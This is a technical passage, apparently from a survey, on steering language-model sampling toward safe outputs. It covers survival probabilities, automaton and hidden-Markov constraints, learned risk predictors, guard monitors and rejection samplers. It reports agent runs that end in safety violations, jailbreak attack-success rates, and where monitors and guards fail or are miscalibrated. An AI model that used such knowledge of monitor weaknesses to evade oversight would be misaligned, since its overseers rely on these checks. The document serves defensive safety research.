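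Since 0.93ⁿ tends to zero, a violation is certain in the long run from every state, which is one of Dhodapkar and Pishori's main findings. The horizon therefore has to be finite, because with an infinite horizon h would be zero everywhere and the safe sampler would be undefined. The certainty arises partly because their chain has no state for an agent that has finished its task. Their recorded runs lasted between 2 and 25 steps, and only 3 per cent of debugging runs and 4 per cent of system-administration runs ended in a violation. As they point out, agents complete their tasks and stop, so the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task.

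The chain also gives the mild level a lower five-step survival probability than the critical level. This happens because the chain pools different kinds of task, and mild states occur disproportionately in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each kind of task, the five-step risk from mild was 85 per cent in research and communication but below 5 per cent in debugging and system administration. Even the current risk level and the kind of task together may not capture everything that affects the next level. A statistical test rejected the Markov property for the five levels, and adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75 to 82 per cent. The matrix calculation is therefore exact for the chain but only a rough approximation for the agent.

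The risk estimate was still good enough for a warning system. A monitor that raised an alarm when the estimated risk passed a threshold caught 36 of 38 violating test runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 runs without violations. A language model that judged each action separately caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13. The comparison favours the monitor, though, because most of the violation labels came from the same rules that define its states.

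### Hidden Markov models and finite automata

A simpler model of text can have the small state that a transformer lacks. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number H of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current one, and then emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the new one. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ctrl-G, a 2024 method, uses such a model. Ctrl-G first trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model's output. During generation, the language model still supplies p(v|s), and the hidden Markov model supplies the survival probabilities.

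The rule has to be a finite automaton. Let wₖ(z, d) be the probability that the next k tokens leave the automaton in an accepting state, if the hidden Markov model is now in state z and the automaton in state d. When no tokens remain, w₀(z, d) is 1 if d is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Before that,

wₖ(z, d) = Σ P(z′|z) Σ P(v|z′) wₖ₋₁(z′, d′),

where the first sum runs over hidden states z′, the second over tokens v, and d′ is the automaton's state after it reads v in state d. The estimate of h(s) is the average of wₖ(z, d) over the hidden states, weighted by how likely each is after the prefix s.

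Suppose the rule bans one word, and the hidden Markov model has a calm state that emits the word 1 per cent of the time and a heated state that emits it 20 per cent of the time. At each step, the model stays in the calm state with probability 0.9 and in the heated state with probability 0.7. The chance that the next token is allowed is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971 from calm and 0.857 from heated. The chance that the next two tokens are both allowed is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.857 = 0.934 from calm and 0.768 from heated. If a prefix makes the two states equally likely, the estimate of h over two tokens is the average of these, 0.851.

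The table of values has one entry for each combination of remaining length, hidden state and automaton state. With 500 tokens, 1,024 hidden states and 100 automaton states, that is 51 million entries, compared with 10²³⁴⁹ possible texts. The entries don't depend on the prompt, so a program can fill in the table once and reuse it. During generation, updating the hidden Markov model takes on the order of H² + HV operations per token, where H is the number of hidden states and V is the vocabulary size. In this example, that is about 52 million operations.

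If the hidden Markov model gives every token some probability, its estimate of h is zero exactly where no valid ending remains, so the combined sampler never breaks the rule. But the sampler produces valid texts in the correct proportions only if the ratios of the hidden Markov model's survival probabilities match those of the language model, which it only roughly approximates. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information such a model carries from past to future is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states, or 10 bits for 1,024 states. In one of their examples, changing "coach" to "employee" in a sentence about a firing barely altered the hidden Markov model's next-word predictions.

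### Better models of the continuation

To improve the imitation, Yidou-Weng and colleagues use the language model's internal representation of the prefix to predict the current hidden state. An ordinary hidden Markov model then predicts the continuation from that state, so the stored table can still be used. Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), reduced next-token perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 60 per cent, and perplexity over longer continuations by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The 10-bit limit still applies, because the hidden Markov model gets information about the prefix only through the hidden state.

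On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, LTLA cut the average toxicity of GPT-2 Large's continuations from 0.254 to 0.015, with 14 per cent more decoding time. The plain hidden Markov model had already reached 0.016, so nearly all of the reduction came from looking ahead rather than from LTLA's better imitation of the language model. The better imitation made more difference to quality. When sentences had to contain given words, both versions included them every time, but LTLA's sentences were closer to human references (BLEU-4 of 0.321 against 0.290).

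Finite automata can't handle unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, because they would need a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets. With two types of bracket and a depth of 50, that is about 10¹⁵ states. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) instead uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack of unclosed items. A valid text must close the top item first and then everything below it. The probability of a valid ending therefore splits into a sum over how many tokens the top item takes to close, and a program can store the probabilities for single items and combine them.

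The computation their method needs grows polynomially. For a text with n tokens left and a stack of height k, one evaluation takes on the order of n²H²k multiplications, times the square of the number of automaton states. With n = 100, H = 1,024 and k = 10, n²H²k alone is about 10¹¹. Scribner and colleagues found that the results matched brute-force calculations on texts of up to ten tokens with two-state hidden Markov models. In their speed tests, the computation grew exponentially with length for Ctrl-G but only polynomially for the new method. The tests overstate this advantage because they used a single type of bracket, for which an automaton only needs to count the current depth. The method has not yet been used to steer an actual language model, partly because a language model's tokens often don't line up with the symbols of a grammar.

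Masked diffusion language models allow a different kind of shortcut, because at any one step they predict each remaining blank independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) combines these predictions with an automaton, so that a backward recursion gives exact probabilities for valid completions under the current predictions. Running the recursion one position at a time more than doubled the time per answer. Repeatedly splitting the text in half and processing the halves in parallel reduced the overhead to 4 per cent. With random sampling, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy on a test of writing function calls from 22.3 to 69.0 per cent.

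Thimmaiah and colleagues showed that Dang and Ermon's decoder is biased. In their smallest example, a three-letter text must consist of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b, and the middle letter is filled in next. If the middle letter is b, either first letter is valid. If it is a, the first letter must also be a, which has a probability of 0.5 under the model's current predictions. Dang and Ermon's decoder therefore chooses a for the middle letter with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. But once the middle letter is a, the model's probability that the first letter is a rises to 0.9. This is the true survival probability, so under Doob's formula the middle letter should be a with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 9/19, or about 47 per cent.

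Computing the true h in advance would require running the model on every possible way of filling the blanks, which is the original problem. Thimmaiah and colleagues instead use a form of sequential Monte Carlo, keeping several partial texts and reweighting each one after the model revises its predictions. In a test on 94 JSON formats with the base version of Dream-7B, 98 per cent of outputs matched the required format with or without the reweighting. This test can't detect the bias, which affects only how often each valid text appears. Average time rose from 22 to 42 seconds with four partial texts.

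### What an automaton can recognise

Any judge with a fixed horizon can be written as an automaton by giving each possible prefix its own state, but that automaton would be as large as the list of all texts. This problem arises even for rules much simpler than harm. For 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, Dang and Ermon used a 21-state automaton that enforces the layout and the numbers already filled in. They left out the rule against repeating a number in a row, column or box because it would have needed an exponentially larger automaton.

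Harm usually depends on meaning. "Mix the two and close the door" is dangerous or harmless depending on what "the two" are, and the text may have named them much earlier or only hinted at them. A paraphrase can keep the danger while changing every word. The toxicity experiment with GPT-2 was computationally feasible because its classifier gives each token a weight and multiplies the weights. This is soft killing in which the chance of being killed depends only on the latest token, so the classifier can't distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one.

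A small automaton can check for banned strings. It only has to track the longest ending of the text so far that is also the start of a banned string, so a list of 1,000 strings of ten characters needs at most about 10,000 states. A model may split the same string into tokens in several ways, so Alpay and Kilictas track characters instead of tokens to catch them all. Small automata can also check output formats. Dang and Ermon's automata for function calls had about 1,000 states, and their one for SQL database queries had about 10,000. They let the SQL automaton be in several states at once to keep it from becoming exponentially large.

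Rules about the order of tool calls may be the most useful case for safety. Dhodapkar and Pishori's 60 combinations form an automaton that reads tool calls instead of words, and a rule such as "never use the network after reading a password" needs only a few states. Their automaton has no access to an email's contents, so it flags any agent that sends one after opening a sensitive file, even if the agent removed the private details first.

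## How well a learned predictor can stand in for survival

Whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning, which no small automaton can check, so developers usually train a neural network to estimate h. The network takes as input either a prefix or the base model's activations on that prefix, and outputs an estimate ĥ between 0 and 1. The safe sampler's formula then uses ĥ in place of h.

### Fitting the final verdict

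The simplest training data are texts that the base model wrote, each with the judge's verdict. Every prefix of a text gets the final verdict as its label, 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. A harmless opening therefore carries the label 0 if the text later turned harmful. That looks like a mistake, but it is how the network learns to look ahead. If texts with a given prefix survive with probability h and the network outputs u, its expected squared error is

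h(1 − u)² + (1 − h)u² = (u − h)² + h(1 − h),

which is smallest when u = h. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same minimum. In the two-token example, one in ten texts that begin with A carries the label 1, so the best output after A is 0.1.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers text with such a classifier. It multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's outputs and renormalises, which is the safe sampler's formula with ĥ in place of h. In one test, GPT2-Medium had to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter, given one of 154 lines by Shakespeare. The base model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and FUDGE 44 per cent. A sampler with exact values of h would succeed whenever a valid line was possible, so most of FUDGE's failures probably come from its approximations.

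Because the training texts contained almost no correct couplets, Yang and Klein used an approximation, training separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and multiplying their outputs. A developer could do the same with predictors for violence, fraud and self-harm, but the product is correct only if the harms occur independently. If two kinds of harm always occur together and the text avoids each with probability 0.9, the true probability of avoiding both is 0.9, but the product is 0.81.

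The training texts also have to come from the base model, because h is a probability about that model's continuations. Einbinder and colleagues met this condition by training on the base model's answers. For a translation task, Yang and Klein instead trained the classifier on a separate dataset of formal and informal sentences. Public safety datasets also fail this condition if other models or people wrote the answers.

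### Fitting each estimate to the next

A label of 0 or 1 is a noisy substitute for a probability. The backward recursion gives a smoother target, and Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compared the two. In their recursive version, the target for an unfinished prefix s is

Σᵥ p(v|s) ĥ(sv),

the average of the network's own current estimates one token later. For a finished text, the target is its actual score. In the two-token example, once the network has learned the scores of the endings, the target after A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 every time, instead of a mixture of zeros and ones. The correct values then spread backwards to the prompt as training continues.

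This target takes its probabilities directly from the base model, so the training texts can come from anywhere. Developers could include openings that the base model rarely writes but an attacker might force on it. But training needs an estimate for every possible next token, and errors spread to earlier positions. If the network wrongly gives A a value of 0.2, the target at the prompt becomes 0.50 instead of 0.44.

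Mudgal and colleagues found that the recursion gave much less noisy predictions when the score was the length of a reply. Using these predictions to choose among 6 candidates for each block of text worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. The advantage disappeared when the score measured helpfulness and harmlessness. The recursive predictor identified which of two finished replies people preferred 63.1 per cent of the time, and the predictor trained on final scores did so 62.9 per cent of the time. The reward model that supplied the scores was right 70.9 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Both predictors therefore lost much of the signal in their training scores, even though the replies were complete and they had no further text to predict.

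### Exponential weights are not survival weights

Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the expected score if the base model writes the rest. If the judge scores harmless outputs 1 and harmful outputs 0, V equals the survival probability h. The safe sampler multiplies by h, so the two methods agree only if λV is replaced by ln h, up to an additive constant.

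No choice of λ removes the difference. In the two-token example, λ = 2.65 gives A the correct probability of 0.136 at the first token. But at the second token, the same λ multiplies the odds of a safe ending by only about 14. The base model's odds of a harmful ending after A are nine to one, so 39 per cent of texts that begin with A still end in harm. Overall, 5.6 per cent of texts are harmful. A larger λ would lower that percentage but make A too rare.

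The difference comes from the objective. Mudgal and colleagues balance the expected score against the KL divergence of the next token alone, with the base model writing everything after it. The whole-text objective leads to a different value function, which Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write as

β ln E[exp(reward/β)],

where the average is over the base model's continuations. If the reward is 0 for safe texts and minus infinity for harmful ones, this is β ln h. Dividing it by β and exponentiating gives h, as the theorem requires.

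The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters too. Mudgal and colleagues' harmlessness score is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, so their V is an average of logarithms. Suppose a prefix leads with equal chance to endings that the classifier scores at 0.99 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.5, but the average logarithm is −2.31. With λ = 1, the decoder would therefore treat the prefix's survival probability as 0.1, a fifth of its true value. If the classifier gives an ending a probability of exactly zero, V is minus infinity for every prefix that could lead to that ending.

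### How errors accumulate

Suppose that ln ĥ is within d of ln h at every prefix, and that ĥ is zero wherever h is. For small d, this means a relative error of about d; for example, d = 0.01 allows errors of about 1 per cent. The approximate sampler picks token v with probability

q̂(v|s) = p(v|s) ĥ(sv) / Σᵤ p(u|s) ĥ(su).

The numerator is off by a factor of at most exp(d). The denominator is a sum of such terms, so it is also off by at most exp(d). In the worst case the two errors point in opposite directions, so the token's probability is off by a factor of at most exp(2d). The probability of a text of T tokens is the product of T such probabilities, so it is off by at most exp(2dT). With d = 0.01, this bound is about 2 per cent for one token but a factor of about 22,000 for 500 tokens.

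In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the judge forbids c. The exact sampler therefore picks a and b half the time each. Suppose the learned predictor ĥ is exact, except that it is 10 per cent too high for every safe prefix that ends in a. The approximate sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent. Over 400 letters, a text made entirely of a's is about 120 million times more likely than it should be, though still extremely unlikely. The total variation distance between the two samplers is about 0.37 at that length and reaches 0.98 at 10,000 letters. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

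In this example the output contains no forbidden letters, because ĥ is still zero after a c. The errors only change the proportions of safe texts. But an ordinary network never outputs exactly zero, so for harmful text d is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If the network in the two-token example gave harmful endings a value of 0.01, 8 per cent of the texts that begin with A would have harmful endings. A practical sampler should therefore run the judge itself wherever its verdict is available, and set ĥ to zero if the judge rejects the text.

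### The recursion as a test

Errors accumulate over a text only if the estimates are inconsistent with one another. If ĥ satisfies the backward recursion at every unfinished prefix, each estimate equals the average of the estimates one token later. The denominator of q̂(v|s) is then ĥ(s), and the intermediate estimates cancel along a text, as the true survival probabilities do. The probability of a finished text y given a prompt x is therefore p(y)ĥ(xy)/ĥ(x), which is within a factor of exp(2d) of the correct value, however long the text is. Rohatgi and colleagues describe such a function as the exact value function for a slightly different target.

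Developers can check the recursion without sampling whole continuations or running the judge. They take a prefix, compute ĥ for its possible next tokens, and compare the weighted average with ĥ for the prefix itself. The three-letter estimates fail everywhere except at the very end: the average is 5 per cent too high after b and 4.5 per cent too low after a. For a general estimate, let

r(s) = ln[Σᵥ p(v|s) ĥ(sv) / ĥ(s)]

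be the mismatch at prefix s. If the judge supplies the values for finished texts, the error in the log-probability of a safe text is ln[h(x)/ĥ(x)] minus the sum of the mismatches along it. Small mismatches of the same sign at every token are therefore more damaging than larger ones that cancel.

The test has to include the final step, where the judge's true verdict replaces the network's estimate. A network that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the recursion perfectly at every earlier step, but a sampler that uses it behaves exactly like the base model at those steps.

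### Why ranking accuracy is not enough

Researchers often evaluate safety classifiers by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the AUC the same, but it can change the sampler a lot.

Such changes arise easily, because developers often add harmful examples to a training set to balance it. Suppose the ratio of harmful to safe texts in the training set for the two-token example is nine times the ratio in the base model's output. A perfect classifier for that set gives A a value of 0.012 instead of 0.1, and B a value of 0.68 instead of 0.95. It still ranks B above A, but the sampler now picks A 2.6 per cent of the time instead of 13.6 per cent.

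Calibration is a stricter requirement. If a predictor is calibrated, then, for example, 70 per cent of the prefixes to which it gives a survival probability of 0.7 do survive. But even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful sampler. A predictor that outputs 0.44 after both A and B is calibrated, because 44 per cent of the base model's texts survive, yet it leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a similar failure by delaying a value function by one step. Its values are all within a factor of two of the true values, but they are the same for every candidate for the next token, so they don't affect which one is chosen. A delayed predictor may still be good enough for deciding when to stop a text, but choosing tokens requires correct ratios between the survival probabilities of candidates that follow the same prefix.

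### Calibrated risk after ten tokens

*ProbGuard* provides the most direct test of calibration for harm. It samples 16 continuations of each unfinished answer and trains a network to predict the share that a judge labels unsafe. Averaging 16 verdicts gives a less noisy target than using a single one. The training data come from 3,000 harmful prompts, with answer prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens. The tests cover three open-weight models and use 1,000 other prompts from each of three datasets.

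The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after ten tokens. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and sampled risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar size and averages the gap between predicted and sampled risk. Both scores are for the PKU dataset, and lower is better. Attack success is the average over six methods for tricking the model into harmful answers, on two further sets of 100 prompts.

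| Monitor | Brier score | ECE | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.401 | 0.420 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.115 | 0.098 | 9.4% |
| ProbGuard-8B | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.75% |

Llama-Guard3 is very badly calibrated but blocks attacks better than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Blocking needs only a well-placed cutoff, and the researchers tuned each monitor's cutoff on held-out data. The safe sampler would use the scores themselves, so Llama-Guard3's poor calibration would distort its sampling. The calibration comparison also favours ProbGuard, because it is the only monitor in the table that the researchers trained to predict these particular shares.

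A Brier score of 0.014 means a typical error of 0.12 in the predicted probability. Some of that error is noise in the sampled risk, since estimates from 16 continuations differed from estimates from 128 by about 0.07. On another dataset, S-Eval, the same model's typical error was 0.24. An error of 0.12 matters little when deciding whether to stop an answer with a risk of 0.9, but it is large for the safe sampler, because that answer's survival probability is only 0.1.

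ProbGuard's score also lags by one step. At each step, its input summarises the base model's 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, but not the token drawn. Two candidate tokens for the same position therefore get the same score until the base model runs for one more step. This delay is acceptable for an alarm, but a sampler would have to run the base model one extra step for every candidate.

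### Warning signs in harmless prefixes

The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a probe, a small network that reads the base model's activations at three layers and outputs a risk score for each token. Its developers wanted it to flag harm once it appears, so their training method gives less weight to the harmless openings of harmful answers. Training a survival predictor requires full weight on those openings, because the predictor must estimate the chance of later harm. If a third of the texts with a certain opening turn harmful, the predictor should assign that opening a risk of one third.

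The probe's score still gave some information about harm that had not yet appeared in the text. The team took 500 prefixes that annotators had marked safe, recorded the score at the last token of each, and sampled eight continuations of each. A separate classifier judged 2 per cent of continuations unsafe in the lowest-scoring group and 43 per cent in the highest, compared with 12 per cent overall. However, the survival rates of these two groups differ only by a factor of about 1.7 (0.98 against 0.57), so Doob's weights for typical prefixes from each would not differ much.

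A second experiment used the scores to choose between continuations. The team picked 16 safe prefixes from which three to five of eight continuations had turned unsafe. From each, they sampled 24 different blocks of 64 tokens, then eight continuations of every block, for 3,072 in total. They discarded the blocks with the highest risk scores and measured how often the rest ended in harm:

| Blocks discarded | Random choice | SingProbe | Perfect ranking |
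|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.22 | near 0 |

When half the blocks were discarded, the probe did as well as a ranking based on the observed outcomes. This was an easy test, because the discarded half must have ended in harm about 99 per cent of the time to bring the average harm rate down from 0.76 to 0.53. Separating blocks that almost always end in harm from the rest takes less precision than ranking the rest, which the probe did less well. The experiment also tests a cutoff rather than weights, and it doesn't measure whether the surviving answers were good.

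*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicted the final verdict from the activations after just one generated token. The paper reports F1 scores, which for harmful answers combine the share found with the share of alarms that are correct. Its figures appear to average this with the equivalent score for safe answers. Averaged over five datasets, the scores were 73 out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and 77 for Qwen3-8B. When the predictor was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, the averages fell to 52 and 63. The first token's activations therefore carry information about later harm, but part of what the predictor learns is specific to the dataset it was trained on.

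Some of these results depend on very few harmful answers. On the HarmEval dataset, ForeSight scored an F1 of 83 for Qwen3-8B and a text classifier scored 50, although both were 98.9 per cent accurate. These figures are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, one of them harmful, where ForeSight caught the harmful answer but also flagged a safe one, and the classifier called everything safe. The classifier's F1 would then be 0 on harmful answers and nearly 100 on safe ones, which averages to 50. Accuracy is uninformative when harm is this rare, and one harmful answer is little evidence of how well a predictor estimates small risks.

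### Looking ahead without training

In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) estimate h afresh at every token instead of training a predictor of it. Their method, SConE, produces a rough continuation for each of the ten most likely next tokens. Generating these with the base model would be slow, so a smaller model that fills in blanks produces each one by revising a draft several times.

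The program then runs the judge, a classifier that returns a probability φ, on that continuation. To cover more than one possible future, SConE also computes the gradient of φ, which indicates how the verdict would change if the words changed slightly. The estimate of h is

φ(c) + ∇φ(c) · (average embedding − embedding of c),

where c is the sampled continuation and an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a text inside the classifier. The average is over texts similar to c, weighted by their approximate probability. This works well if φ is nearly linear around c. It would miss a small change of wording that turns a harmless sentence into a threat.

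In the detoxification test, Llama-3.2 1B generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each of 400 prompts. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and the perplexity of the text under a much larger model (lower is better).

| Method | Toxic, all prompts | Toxic, toxic prompts only | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.25% | 64.5% | 12.2 |
| Best of 10 | 2.75% | 4.5% | 15.5 |
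| SConE | 0.25% | 0% | 14.9 |

SConE's text was less toxic and slightly more fluent than the least toxic of ten complete texts. But the same classifier steered and scored the text, so the result shows that the lookahead works but doesn't establish that people would find the text harmless. The continuations were also much shorter than typical chat answers, so errors had little chance to accumulate.

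It is also unclear how closely SConE follows Doob's formula. The paper's equations multiply each token's probability by the estimate of h, but its printed algorithm applies a softmax to the estimates, which amounts to multiplying by their exponentials instead. The algorithm as printed would be a form of controlled decoding.

### The cost of scoring tokens

Implemented literally, the safe sampler needs ĥ for every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) estimates that scoring k candidates with a separate network of N parameters takes about 2Nk arithmetic operations, because the network needs about 2N per token. Its scorer was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The table compares the operations needed for scoring with those needed to run GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

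| Candidates scored per token | Extra computation, relative to the base model |
|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, one at a time | 8,000 times |
| Top 200 | 32 times |
| Top 20 | 3.2 times |
| One sampled candidate | 0.16 times |

Yang and Klein scored the top 200 candidates, using a much lighter network than this one. Keeping only the top k also changes the sampler, because every other token gets probability zero. This hardly matters on an ordinary question, but after an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps", the tokens that lead back to safety may be outside the top 20, leaving only bad options to sample from.

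Another solution is to score all candidates in a single pass. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of methods that learn from rewards, describes one such system, FaRMA.

According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the older methods are slow because they query the scorer separately for each candidate. A single-pass scorer reads the prefix once and outputs a value for every possible next token. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) trained a scorer of this kind to imitate a slower one that reads each candidate. The faster scorer achieved a comparable balance between toxicity and fluency.

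A sampler can also avoid scoring most candidates. It draws one token from the base model and accepts it with probability ĥ(sv)/M, where M is at least as large as the estimate for any candidate. If it rejects the token, it draws again. Accepted tokens follow q̂ exactly, and the sampler doesn't have to drop unlikely candidates. If the estimates satisfy the recursion, the average number of draws is M/ĥ(s). With M = 1, that is 1.001 draws when the survival probability is 0.999 and 2.3 at the prompt of the two-token example, so the extra draws occur mainly at risky prefixes.

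Probes add the least computation when the sampler scores one candidate at a time. SingProbe added less than 0.5 per cent to the time per token, because it reuses activations that the base model computes anyway. But the base model computes them only after reading a token, so comparing 20 candidates requires 20 base-model steps. SConE is among the most computationally intensive methods, with ten candidates per token and two chains of 20 revisions for each, although many of these can run in parallel.

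Scoring blocks of tokens instead of single tokens requires fewer scores, so less error builds up. A 500-token text contains only 16 blocks of 32 tokens. If a sampler could weight whole blocks by ĥ, the worst-case factor for d = 0.01 would fall from about 22,000 to 1.4. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, predictors helped little when they adjusted every token, but substantially when they chose the best of several blocks. However, this method always keeps the highest-scoring block, so it doesn't preserve the base model's relative probabilities for safe answers.

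## Whether extra sampling can correct a poor estimate

A sampler that uses a poor survival estimate ĥ produces safe texts in the wrong proportions, and the distortion can grow with every token. The sampler can reduce the distortion by drawing extra text and discarding some of it. How well this works depends on how much it discards at a time and how it decides what to keep.

Whole-text rejection needs no estimate. Restarting from the prompt after every rejection gives exactly the safe sampler's distribution and takes 1/h(prompt) draws on average, which is 2.3 in the two-token example and 10,000 when the survival probability is 0.0001.

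The number of draws needed also varies widely. At a survival probability of 0.0001, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one safe text, so a real system would have to set a limit. With a limit of ten, every attempt fails 0.3 per cent of the time in the two-token example and 90 per cent of the time at a survival probability of 0.01. The limit doesn't bias the texts that pass, because every attempt draws from the same distribution, but the system needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal, for when all attempts fail.

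The attempts are independent, so a program can run them in parallel to save time. It should number them in advance and return the accepted text with the lowest number, because returning whichever finishes first would favour short answers.

### Redrawing only the last claim

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) rejects text one claim at a time. A claim is a stretch of text that expresses a complete thought, and the program looks for its end wherever a full stop or line break is likely. A guard model then checks the text so far. If its probability for "safe" doesn't exceed its highest probability for any harmful category by a set margin, the program deletes only the last claim and draws a new one.

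Let a(s) be the probability that the next claim after prefix s passes the check. Redrawing a claim until it passes divides its probability by a(s), so a safe text y made of claims b₁…bₙ after prompt x has probability

p(y) / [a(x) × a(xb₁) × … × a(xb₁…bₙ₋₁)].

The safe sampler assigns the same text a probability of p(y)/h(x). The two distributions agree only if the product of the a's is the same for every safe text.

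Kang and colleagues state a theorem that claim-by-claim rejection gives the conditioned distribution whenever some safe text exists and no safe text begins with a prefix that the guard rejects. The two-token example meets both conditions but contradicts the theorem. If each token is a claim, the procedure is the same as local masking, which gives the safe A text a probability of 0.60, while the conditioned distribution gives it 0.136.

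The proof adds up the redraws incorrectly. Let u be the probability that a claim fails after a given prefix, and v the probability of one particular safe claim. The program can write that claim on the first try, the second, and so on, so its total probability is v + uv + u²v + … = v/(1 − u). The proof multiplies each term by an extra 1 − u, so its sum is v. It then divides the whole text's probability by a single constant, h(prompt), but the procedure divides by a separate 1 − u for each prefix. In the example, 1 − u is 0.1 after A and 0.95 after B.

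The theorem does hold when the chance of passing the next check is the same whatever came before, and claim-by-claim rejection can then take far fewer draws than restarting from the prompt. If an answer has 16 claims and each passes half the time, claim-by-claim rejection draws 32 claims on average. Restarting draws 131,070, even if each attempt stops at its first rejected claim. The distortion is also small if the chances of passing vary little. If they all lie between 0.98 and 1, the relative probability of two safe 16-claim answers is off by a factor of at most 1.38.

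The bias is serious when an early claim determines how the text is likely to end. Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request by promising instructions 70 per cent of the time and refusing 30 per cent of the time. The survival probability is 0.02 after a promise and 0.98 after a refusal. The safe sampler would begin 4.5 per cent of its answers with the promise. If the guard accepts the promise, claim-by-claim rejection leaves that share at 70 per cent and redraws the later claims until they pass.

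Some prefixes may have no acceptable next claim, and redrawing would then go on forever. C-SafeGen therefore perturbs the model's stored activations after too many redraws, for example by adding random noise. This can allow generation to continue, but the new text no longer comes from the base model's distribution, and the theorem does not cover this step.

### A risk bound that survives the error

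C-SafeGen's safety guarantee rests on tests of the decoder and doesn't depend on the theorem about proportions. Kang and colleagues run the decoder on held-out prompts, average the guard's risk scores for the answers, and add a margin for sampling error. With 500 prompts, an average score of 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is just under 0.04. The proof bounds only the average risk, although the wording of the guarantee suggests that it covers the risk of each answer. To certify several decoder settings at once, the method divides the permitted chance of error between them, so each of ten settings gets 0.5 per cent instead of 5.

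The same calculation would work for any decoder, including the unmodified base model. It can't detect distortion among safe answers, and it measures risk only by the guard's scores on prompts like the held-out ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack could invalidate it.

C-SafeGen was tested on two Llama-3.1 models, using harmful requests with suffixes optimised to bypass safety training. It had the lowest risk of the methods compared and took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guard reused its computations for claims it had already checked. Picking the safest of ten complete answers took over 40 seconds and left a higher risk. The higher risk is plausible when safe answers are rare, since all ten may be harmful, while C-SafeGen can keep redrawing. The experiments measured risk and time, so they don't show how far the answers departed from the base model's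 proportions.

### Accepting tokens by their survival probability

The bias disappears if the program accounts for possible continuations when deciding whether to accept a token or block. The single-candidate sampler described earlier does this. It accepts candidate v after prefix s with probability h(sv)/M, where M is an upper bound on h(sv). With M = 1, the program in the two-token example accepts A 10 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent of the time, which gives A its correct share of 0.136.

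But with M = 1, this saves no draws over restarting from the prompt. Choosing the next token after s takes 1/h(s) draws on average, and the sampler reaches s with probability p(s)h(s)/h(prompt). The factors of h(s) cancel when averaging over prefixes, so each position takes an average of 1/h(prompt) draws if every prefix has some safe continuation. In the example, each of the two positions takes 2.27 draws, and whole-text rejection also draws 2.27 texts of two tokens each.

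Choosing M separately for each prefix reduces the number of draws. Suppose the prompt's survival probability is 0.01 and no single token more than doubles the survival probability. With M set to twice h(s), sampling takes two draws per token on average, or 1,000 for a 500-token answer, compared with 50,000 for whole-text rejection.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a function to predict a suitable M for each prefix, and calls the logarithm of M a baseline. M is chosen so that a candidate's estimate exceeds it with probability at most δ. When an estimate does exceed M, the formula requires an acceptance probability above 1. The program can only accept the candidate with certainty, so the best candidates end up too rare. In the two-token example, M = 0.95 is exact and takes 2.16 draws for the first token. Lowering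 M to 0.5 reduces that to 1.92 draws but raises A's share to 0.23. A larger δ allows a lower M, which reduces the number of draws but increases this error.

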